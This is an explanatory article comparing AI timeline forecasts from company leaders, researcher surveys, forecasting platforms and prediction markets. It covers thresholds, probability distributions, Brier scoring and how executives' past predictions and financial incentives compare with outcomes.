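# Comparing sources of AI timeline forecasts: company executives, expert surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets

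## What is being forecast, and who makes the forecasts?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually the ability to do most of the work that people now do. Governments and investors base decisions on these forecasts. Most of the published dates come from the heads of AI companies, surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms and prediction markets, and the dates vary widely.

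In September 2026, suggested dates for advanced AI ranged from that month to 2098. OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the release might open the era of artificial general intelligence, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. In the same month, the research group AI Impacts published its latest survey of AI researchers. The researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. For every occupation, rather than every task, their even-odds date was 2098.

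### Who makes the forecasts

Company leaders make their forecasts in interviews, essays, posts and remarks at product launches. They choose the occasion and the wording, and they never have to return to the subject. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the leaders' range as two to five years as of January 2025 and criticizes them for not making clear what they are predicting.

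Researchers mostly give their forecasts through questionnaires. AI Impacts writes to thousands of people who have published at leading AI venues, asks them for years or probabilities, and reports the median. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and does not update the median between rounds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) instead returns to the same group each month with new questions. Its members are AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and proven forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 wave.

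On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, anyone can open an account, enter a probability or a spread of dates, and change it at any time. The site combines the entries into a running estimate called the community prediction. Its main question on artificial general intelligence has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, and 80,000 Hours recorded a median of 2033 in February 2026.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if an event happens by a given date and nothing if it does not. If the contract trades at 30 cents, people read that as a chance of roughly 30%. The price can change with every trade. Some markets use real money, while others, such as Manifold, have run on play money.

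### A date needs a threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), traces the second term to a 2016 essay by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky and notes that later modellers often defined it numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects, a narrower system that was extremely good at scientific research might qualify without being AGI.

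The phrases "most or all" and "as well as people" are vague, and each forecaster interprets them differently. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists.

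LEAP's threshold is much higher. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert on the panel sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and expects this around 2050 if it ever happens. The two groups of respondents also differ, so the definitions don't explain the whole gap. But LEAP's definition makes it harder to answer "already here", as Cybernews's respondents did.

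Secondary sources also misstate the thresholds being forecast. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. 80,000 Hours changes this to "better or more cheaply", so a machine that did the tasks more cheaply but worse would qualify. The RAND review, by Sarma and colleagues, gives the correct definition in its summary, but its chapter on methods attaches the AI Impacts dates to a far weaker one, machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That wording comes from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in 2016. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their text and that the human authors checked every citation. The citations may well be sound, but the wrong definition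 remained. Readers who find a date second-hand would do well to look up the original question.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasters who agree on the threshold could still be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it comes into wide use in products and workplaces; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effects. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and someone who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

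The delay between a technology's arrival and its wide use or economic effects can vary greatly. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, since software needs no new wiring. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts AI's capability and its adoption separately. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. For the wait from then until AI does half of those jobs, he gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. Medians do not strictly add, but these put his forecast for wide use around the mid-2040s. A headline could accurately report either date as his forecast.

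Both survey questions at the start of this section concern capability. For full automation of labour, the question about occupations, AI Impacts asks when machines *could be built* to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone then employs them. The RAND review describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well, but the question does not include that condition. Deployment therefore cannot explain the 56-year gap between the two answers, at least if respondents read the question as written.

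LEAP also asked about transformation directly, by having panelists rank AI's likely impact by 2040 against past technologies. Experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI would rank with agriculture or higher. Their AGI forecast implies about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (the 80% chance that it comes this century, times a 25% chance that it comes by then if it comes at all). The comparison is rough because the 35% is built from averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the 20% is built from medians. Still, some panelists seem to expect AI to remake society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

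### Forecasts as distributions

A probabilistic forecast divides 100% probability among the coming years and "never". The chance that the event will have happened by a given year is the sum of the probabilities up to and including that year. The median date is the year in which this sum reaches 50%, and the 10% and 25% points are defined the same way. These earlier points often matter more than the median to anyone who has to prepare. Forecasters rarely report a mean, because it is undefined if "never" has any probability.

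These distributions usually stretch further toward late dates than early ones, because the present limits how early AGI can arrive. If the AGI that LEAP describes arrives this century, the median expert gives it a 25% chance of coming by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The 50% date is eleven years after the 25% date, but the 75% date is another fifteen years later. These percentages all assume that AGI arrives this century. With an 80% chance of that, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40%, so the panel does not think AGI is more likely than not by then.

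A median alone gives very little information about the near future. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, are writing in late 2026. Anna thinks AGI will take about two decades of fairly predictable work. Ben thinks present methods might produce it very soon, but that if they fail, the wait could be extremely long.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2031 | 1% | 25% |
| 10% point | 2037 | 2028 |
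| 25% point | 2041 | 2031 |
| Median | 2045 | 2045 |

The forecasts have similar medians, but their probabilities of arrival within five years differ by a factor of 25.

Forecasts with similar medians can differ widely in the early years. When a forecaster publishes only a point or two, someone else ends up guessing those years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compiled older forecasts in a common format. In that compilation, AI Impacts' 2022 survey has a median of 2059 and Karnofsky's personal forecast has a median of 2060, but the chance of arrival by 2030 is 12% for the survey and 24% for Karnofsky. Karnofsky never gave that 24% figure. He had written that he saw about a 50% chance by 2060, about two-thirds by 2100, and more than 10% by 2036. Epoch fitted a curve through the 2060 and 2100 figures, ignored the one for 2036, and read the 2030 figure off the curve, warning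 that the result would miss parts of what he believed. Someone who believed there was a 24% chance by 2030 would be unlikely to describe the chance by 2036 as "more than 10%".

### Deciding what counts, and keeping score

Scoring a forecast requires resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus's AGI question has four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours finds them too strict, since robotics lags behind and a system could do remote office work long before it met them. It also finds them too lax, since they include no test of long projects or original scientific insight. Sarma and colleagues argue that checkable criteria have to be narrower than the general idea of AGI, which makes them easier to meet, and that platform dates are therefore probably too early. The robotics condition pushes the dates later, so the net effect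 is uncertain.

Instead of using a checklist, LEAP asks whether more than half of its own panelists will agree that AGI exists. This keeps the concept broad, but makes the forecast partly a prediction about future opinion. AI Impacts defines its events carefully but doesn't specify who would judge whether they have happened. Executives usually specify neither a definition nor a judge, so they can decide later what they meant.

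Once outcomes are known, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. Calibration is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that a forecast is informative. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

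The Brier score penalises that kind of emptiness as well as plain error. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to a bill passing, 70% to an interest-rate cut and 20% to a minister resigning. The bill passes, and neither of the other events happens. The squared errors are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which average to 0.18. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. Giving 100% to the bill and the rate cut and 0% to the resignation would have scored 0.33, because the squared error on the rate cut would have been 1.

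The score also rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

Superforecasters are people selected because their past forecasts were unusually accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave the name to the best performers in forecasting tournaments they ran in the 2010s, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within about a year. The pooled forecasts of these generalists can match or beat those of specialists when the question is well specified.

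### An event that happens once

These methods need many resolved questions, and the first arrival of AGI will supply only one. If AGI has arrived by the end of 2031, Ben's 25% gets a squared error of 0.56 and Anna's 1% gets 0.98. If it hasn't, Ben gets 0.06 and Anna gets almost zero. Either way, one of them scores better, but nobody learns whether Ben's 25% was well calibrated, because that would take dozens of comparable events to which he had also given 25%. Testing the median they share would mean waiting until 2045, and would still give only one result.

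No source has a direct record of accuracy on AGI, so readers have to judge each one by its information, its incentives and, for surveys and platforms, who took part. Executives see unreleased systems that most survey respondents do not. A company raising money benefits from predicting an early date, while traders lose money if they are wrong. People who choose to forecast AI in their spare time may hold unusual views about it.

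Results on nearer-term questions are the closest thing to a test, though 80,000 Hours cautions that skill at forecasting current events may not carry over to radically new developments. These results can arrive quickly. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked about the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

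## What have AI company leaders predicted, and what has come true?

The most quoted forecasts come from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI. They made most of these forecasts aloud, so the exact wording depends on who wrote it down. Transcripts exist for Amodei's 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), and the January 2026 Davos sessions, which the World Economic Forum published.

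The wording of the remaining statements comes from journalists. Morris's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024) and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) quote Musk. Fast Company (2024) summarizes an essay by Amodei, and Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) collects predictions from early 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman. Paul and Rozen's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* draws on a recording of a Meta staff meeting.

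| Made | Prediction and threshold | Confidence | Deadline | Outcome by October 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | Over an hour's talk, a model seems like "a generally well educated human" | "could" | August 2025 to August 2026 | Roughly met | Patel |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" | "probably" | Around the end of 2025 | Missed | Morris |
| Musk, May 2024 | AGI, undefined | None given | 2025 | Missed | Gizmodo |
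| Amodei, October 2024 | AI that exceeds human intelligence | "could" | 2026 at the earliest | Open | Fast Company |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than people "at almost everything" | "relatively confident" | Early 2027 to early 2028 | Open | Axios |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI during Donald Trump's term, as reportedly told to Trump | None given | January 2029 | Open | Axios |
| Hassabis, 2025, reaffirmed January 2026 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | 50% | End of the decade | Open | World Economic Forum |
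| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | "I think" | June to September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes essentially all code | "may" | March 2026 | Did not happen | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields, and able to do any remote work | 70–80% | March 2027 to March 2029 | Open | Council on Foreign Relations |
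| Altman, October 2025 | "Intern-level" AI research assistant | "plausible" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | Engadget |
| Altman, October 2025 | "Legitimate AI researcher" | "plausible" | March 2028 | Open | Engadget |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does "most, maybe all" of software engineers' work end to end | "might" | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open | World Economic Forum |
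| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | "might" by the first date | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open | World Economic Forum |
| Zuckerberg, early 2026, as he recalled it in July | Development of AI agents speeds up | "expected" | Mid-2026 | Missed, by his own account | Paul and Rozen |
| Zuckerberg, July 2026 | Meta sees larger benefits from its AI investments | Expects it | October 2026 to January 2027 | Open | Paul and Rozen |

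Of these forecasts, only Musk's was for AGI by a date that has already passed. The others whose dates have passed were about something narrower.

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold, and gave two or three years for a model that could pass for a well-educated person in conversation, which is much easier than doing that person's job. People often remember this as a forecast of human-level AI within that time. When the two men spoke again in 2026, Patel thought the forecast about conversation had been about right.

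"As early as 2026" is harder to score because it gives only the earliest date Amodei thought likely enough to mention, so it wouldn't be wrong even if such a system arrived in 2040. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's risks, that powerful AI could be one or two years away or "considerably further out". That allows a much later date than his remarks at Davos the same month, when he said his 2026–27 date was not "that far off" and that he found it very hard to see how powerful AI could take longer than a few years.

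Hassabis gave a probability and a demanding threshold and kept to both for a year, but his timing is slightly unclear. At Davos he reaffirmed a 50% chance by the end of the decade, but *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes him as saying "five to 10 years", which, counted from January 2026, means 2031 at the earliest.

Press reports tend to make these statements sound more certain. According to Kahn, Amodei told a Davos audience that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the transcript, Amodei begins what appears to be the same forecast with "I don't know", and says that models "might" be six to twelve months from doing "most, maybe all" of the work.

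### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, a window that ended on 10 September. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ..."

Fortune (2025) reported this as 90% of "all the code produced", though Amodei had not said whose code he meant. A photo caption in the article also changed the "may" in the twelve-month forecast to "will". The original "may" was vague, since a person could use it for a 20% chance or a 60% chance.

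In October 2025, after the deadline had passed, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that this was the case "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

*Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), by Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had spoken with Anthropic employees, disputes the claim. It estimates that AI wrote about 50% of merged code across the company, meaning code that engineers have accepted into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Counting every useful script as well, including those run once and thrown away, would bring the company-wide share closer to 90% than to 50%.

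For the wider industry, AI Productivity's *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months* (2026) cites figures of about 25% of code written by AI at Google and 30% at Microsoft. The Google figure dates from late 2024, before Amodei made his forecast, so it can't show whether he was right. The Microsoft figure is from mid-2025, within the period his forecast covered.

| Whose code, and how counted | Share written by AI in 2025 | Was Amodei right? |
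|---|---|---|
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic | Closer to 90% than 50% | Arguably |
| All merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| Code at Microsoft | About 30% | No |

Redwood Research considers merged code the fairest measure and, to be charitable to Amodei, applies his forecast only to Anthropic. Even on that reading his forecast was wrong, and it was much further off if he meant the whole software industry.

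The share then rose quickly, but reports differ on how far. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, gives a lower figure for a later month, with Claude writing over 80% of merged code in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. "Over 80%" could include 90%, but Anthropic would probably have said so if it had passed 90%. Fourteen months after the forecast, the company still hadn't clearly reached the level that Amodei expected within six. Redwood Research, which was sceptical of his forecast, had guessed nine to fifteen months, and that may also have been a little early.

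Even if AI wrote 90% of the code, that would not mean it did 90% of the work. Engineers still decide what to build and check the result, and AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. Redwood Research guesses that at that share, Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive.

### Musk's moving dates

In a 2020 *New York Times* interview quoted by AGIRecord, a website that logs such predictions, Musk put AI "vastly smarter than humans" less than five years away. In an April 2024 interview, he expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Tangermann's *Smarter Than Elon* quotes him as also saying "probably next year, within two years" in that interview, which would allow until April 2026. A month later, a Google product head asked him how long until AGI, and he answered "Next year". By late 2025 he was saying that xAI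 might achieve AGI in 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and would be by the end of 2027.

There is no agreed test for whether AI is "smarter than any human", but we can judge the predictions that it would be by the end of 2025, because Musk himself still described the milestone as yet to come in January 2026.

Forecasters should move their dates when they learn that progress is slower than expected, so a moved date matters less than whether the predicted event is getting closer. In the 21 months between April 2024 and January 2026, Musk's preferred date for AI smarter than any human moved by 12 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. His outer limit moved by 20 months, from April 2026 to the end of 2027. Measured by the outer limit, such AI was about as far off in January 2026 as it had been in April 2024.

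Quartz reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered Musk a $1 million bet that AI would not be smarter than humans by the end of 2025, and that another chief executive offered $10 million. Musk ended his Davos session by telling the audience that, for quality of life, it is better to be "an optimist and wrong" than "a pessimist and right", which is a poor basis for a forecast.

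Musk's 2026 prediction has less than three months left to come true. Nobody has agreed to judge it, and in September OpenAI's president was already hinting at AGI, so someone may well declare Musk right in December regardless of what the systems can do.

### OpenAI's research intern

Altman has mostly avoided giving a date for AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025) reports that when asked for one in October 2025, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and that he would rather name a target and define it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave targets of an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

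These were goals. Altman called them "plausible" and warned in a post that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them. The Information nonetheless described the schedule as a "very specific prediction". A company can put money and staff behind its own goals and decide later what counts as reaching them, so meeting them is weaker evidence of foresight than correctly forecasting something outside the company's control.

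On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completed such tasks only one time in five might qualify.

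The evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) had done what researchers asked, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and those tasks are much shorter than "a few days". Human interns also need help, so this doesn't disprove the claim, but a stricter definition, such as a system that finishes most multi-day tasks alone, could have led to a different verdict.

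OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time was lower than human time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Researchers are also running more experiments each, but OpenAI notes that its computing power grew over the same period. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results.

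### Right direction, early dates

Zuckerberg's forecast is unusual because he acted on it at great expense and then said it was wrong. He told staff in July 2026 that Meta's executives had been "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, and worried about moving too slowly, when they began planning a reorganization in January and February. In May the company laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. By July he said that, over at least four months, agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected".

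Over roughly the same months, OpenAI recorded rising success rates and heavier use of agents among its own researchers. Both accounts can be true, because progress at one company's research lab is weak evidence of how quickly another company can reorganize its staff around the technology.

The leaders correctly predicted that AI would take over a large share of technical work within years, not decades. AI's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to over 80% in little more than a year, although this took longer than Amodei had said. Where a deadline has passed and outsiders can check the result, the leaders' predicted dates have usually been too early. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", but he often forecasts only one to three years ahead, so that margin is about as long as the forecast.

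Forecasts that underestimated AI progress are easier to find among outsiders than among company leaders. LEAP's median expert forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and AI had almost reached that length by early May. The closest example among the leaders is Amodei's admission to Patel that he might not have predicted the "specific direction of code".

On the short-term questions with a clear result, the leaders mostly did no better than people who named longer dates. Marcus was right about 2025. A Redwood Research author, who had expected Amodei's coding forecast to fail, estimates having given slightly more than twice as much probability as Amodei to what actually happened (a difference of a little over one bit). The author made this estimate afterwards, without having written down a full set of probabilities beforehand, and had to infer Amodei's from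 a single sentence.

The comparison on AGI itself is lopsided for now, because a forecast of AGI by 2025 can have failed by October 2026, but it is too early to judge a forecast of AGI in 2050. Each year without AGI therefore adds to the list of failed short forecasts, even if the long ones turn out to be much further from the truth. If the system Hassabis describes arrives in 2029, he and Amodei will have been far closer than the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey, published in September 2026, who collectively gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042.

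The predictions that people remember are also a skewed sample. "AI will write 90% of code" made headlines because it was bold, and bold forecasts with short deadlines fail more often than cautious ones. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements, including six by Musk, four of them about self-driving cars, and two each by Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg. The list leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Such lists also leave out vague statements that have no deadline to miss, such as Altman's in February 2025 that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" (quoted in Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Amodei, by contrast, gave a number and a date that other people could check.

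## Do executives' inside knowledge and interests make their forecasts better or worse?

Early access to new systems should improve AI company leaders' forecasts, at least for the next year. The need to raise money pushes their dates earlier, though some other interests push them later.

### What insiders see first

Staff can use a model before the company releases it. They know which training runs worked and how much computing power the company has ordered. They can also measure the share of the company's research that AI does, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026).

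Companies seldom announce when staff first used a model, so outsiders can usually work out only the minimum lead staff had over the public. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra, and OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, so its staff had Astra at least four weeks before the first customers. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March and published the result on 8 May, so Anthropic had the model at least five weeks before the public saw the result. Staff presumably had both models for some time before the August report and the March test. A reasonable guess is that the lead is usually two to four months.

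A lead of that size helps much more with short forecasts than with long ones. Suppose each month brings surprises of about the same size, unrelated to earlier ones. Already knowing the next three months would then cut the typical error of a one-year forecast by about 13%, and that of a ten-year forecast by about 1%.

Insiders can forecast their companies' computing power further ahead than outsiders can. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But executives can know how much computing power their company will have in 2030 without knowing what its models will be able to do.

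Executives' early access to internal data would matter more if AI were about to speed up AI research sharply, because the next few months of data could then change the outlook for the whole decade. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects something like this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 he put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. But Sarma and colleagues note that people in the same organizations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

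### Money, staff and regulation

Raising capital gives executives the clearest reason to forecast early dates. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-sale filing on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and published its report on AI building itself later that week. It made the full filing, an S-1, public in October. Press reports put the company's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. That is roughly 43 to 57 times its revenue over the previous twelve months, so buyers at that price would have to expect enormous growth.

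Going public also gives executives reasons to be careful. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements, and missing a predicted date could hurt the share price. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

Recruiting probably gives executives another incentive to forecast early dates, because a researcher who thinks AGI is close has more reason to join a leading lab now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. That reputation matters more to a recruit who thinks dangerous AI is near.

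The effect on sales is less clear. Predicting that AI will soon write most code encourages customers to buy coding tools before their competitors do. But a prediction of AGI within two years could lead customers to put off long contracts, or their employees to resist the product.

A company that wants regulation its smaller rivals would struggle to meet gains from forecasting early dates, while one that wants no new rules does better by forecasting late dates or saying nothing. Kristian Kersting, a researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies present AI as so dangerous that only they can be trusted to operate it. Sarma and colleagues warn that labs may be reluctant to share measures of how far AI has automated their research, partly because they fear regulators, bad publicity and helping competitors.

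### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI also had a contractual interest in when AGI arrived. Microsoft, its largest backer, held commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which left much room for dispute. The Information later reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

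| Period | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI | Microsoft would have lost rights to OpenAI's technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to confirmation by an independent expert panel | Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its share of revenue and its access to research methods, but kept its rights to models and products through 2032 |
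| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, or at least to threaten to. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company worried about a premature declaration. OpenAI (2025) announced the expert panel as part of a wider renegotiation. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. The Irish Times's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position, who said the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

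Comparing OpenAI's public remarks before and after the clause ended gives a rough check on whether the clause influenced them. Altman called AGI an overloaded term in October 2025, when reaching it would still have relieved OpenAI of payments to Microsoft. Brockman hinted at AGI in September 2026, when reaching it would have changed nothing in the contract. If the clause had driven their remarks, OpenAI would more likely have hinted at AGI before the clause ended than after, although two remarks by different people are weak evidence.

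A separate deal with Amazon may have created a similar incentive. In February 2026, The Information reported that $35 billion of a planned $50 billion investment would depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a share sale, though Reuters could not immediately verify this (CNA, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*). Amazon had paid the whole amount by August (Lee, 2026, *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*). The payment doesn't show that anyone thought AGI had arrived, because OpenAI had filed to go public in June, which may have met the condition.

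### Sincere and still biased

Executives' forecasts can be sincere and still tend to be too early, because people who think AGI is a century away rarely start companies to build it. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he began as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him AI would be the best way to speed up medical research. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that the gap between academics and industry leaders may simply reflect such career choices.

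Founders of AI companies can be honest and still forecast AGI too early, because people who expect it soon may be more likely to start such companies. Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed people estimate when AGI will arrive, and their average turns out to be right. If the 20 with the earliest dates start AI companies, the founders' forecasts will all be too early.

This kind of selection is harder to detect than promotion. A promoter may give investors and colleagues different dates, but a founder who sincerely believes in an early date gives it to everyone, so checking for sincerity can't remove the bias. However, people who bet on rapid progress in the mid-2010s were right about much of what followed, so the founders may have had better judgement than the wider group as well as more optimism.

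Studies of ordinary businesses have found the two errors one might expect from AI executives, too much optimism and too much confidence. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed nearly 3,000 new business owners for *Entrepreneurs' perceived chances for success* (1988). About 81% put their own chance of success at seven in ten or better, and a third considered success certain. They gave lower odds to other businesses like theirs.

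Established managers do better on average. In *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs*, Jose Maria Barrero (2022) compared American managers' forecasts of their own firms' sales growth with actual growth. The forecasts were not too optimistic overall, but the managers underestimated how uncertain their sales were. They were also too optimistic after good results and too pessimistic after bad ones. AI leaders have had several very good years. If they resemble Barrero's managers, their predicted dates for AGI will be too early and their ranges too narrow. However, forecasting next year's sales is a much more familiar task than forecasting AGI.

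### Telling belief from promotion

Leaders who expect rapid progress should be willing to take actions that will lose them money if they are wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the payments would take most of its revenue at that rate. Mowshowitz puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion, and paying for those would require a lot more growth.

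These fixed costs could leave Anthropic short of cash and at greater risk of default if growth is slower than expected, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company is clearly counting on demand for its products, but very good coding tools could meet that goal even if it never builds AGI. Its spending is therefore better evidence of its revenue forecast than of when it expects AGI.

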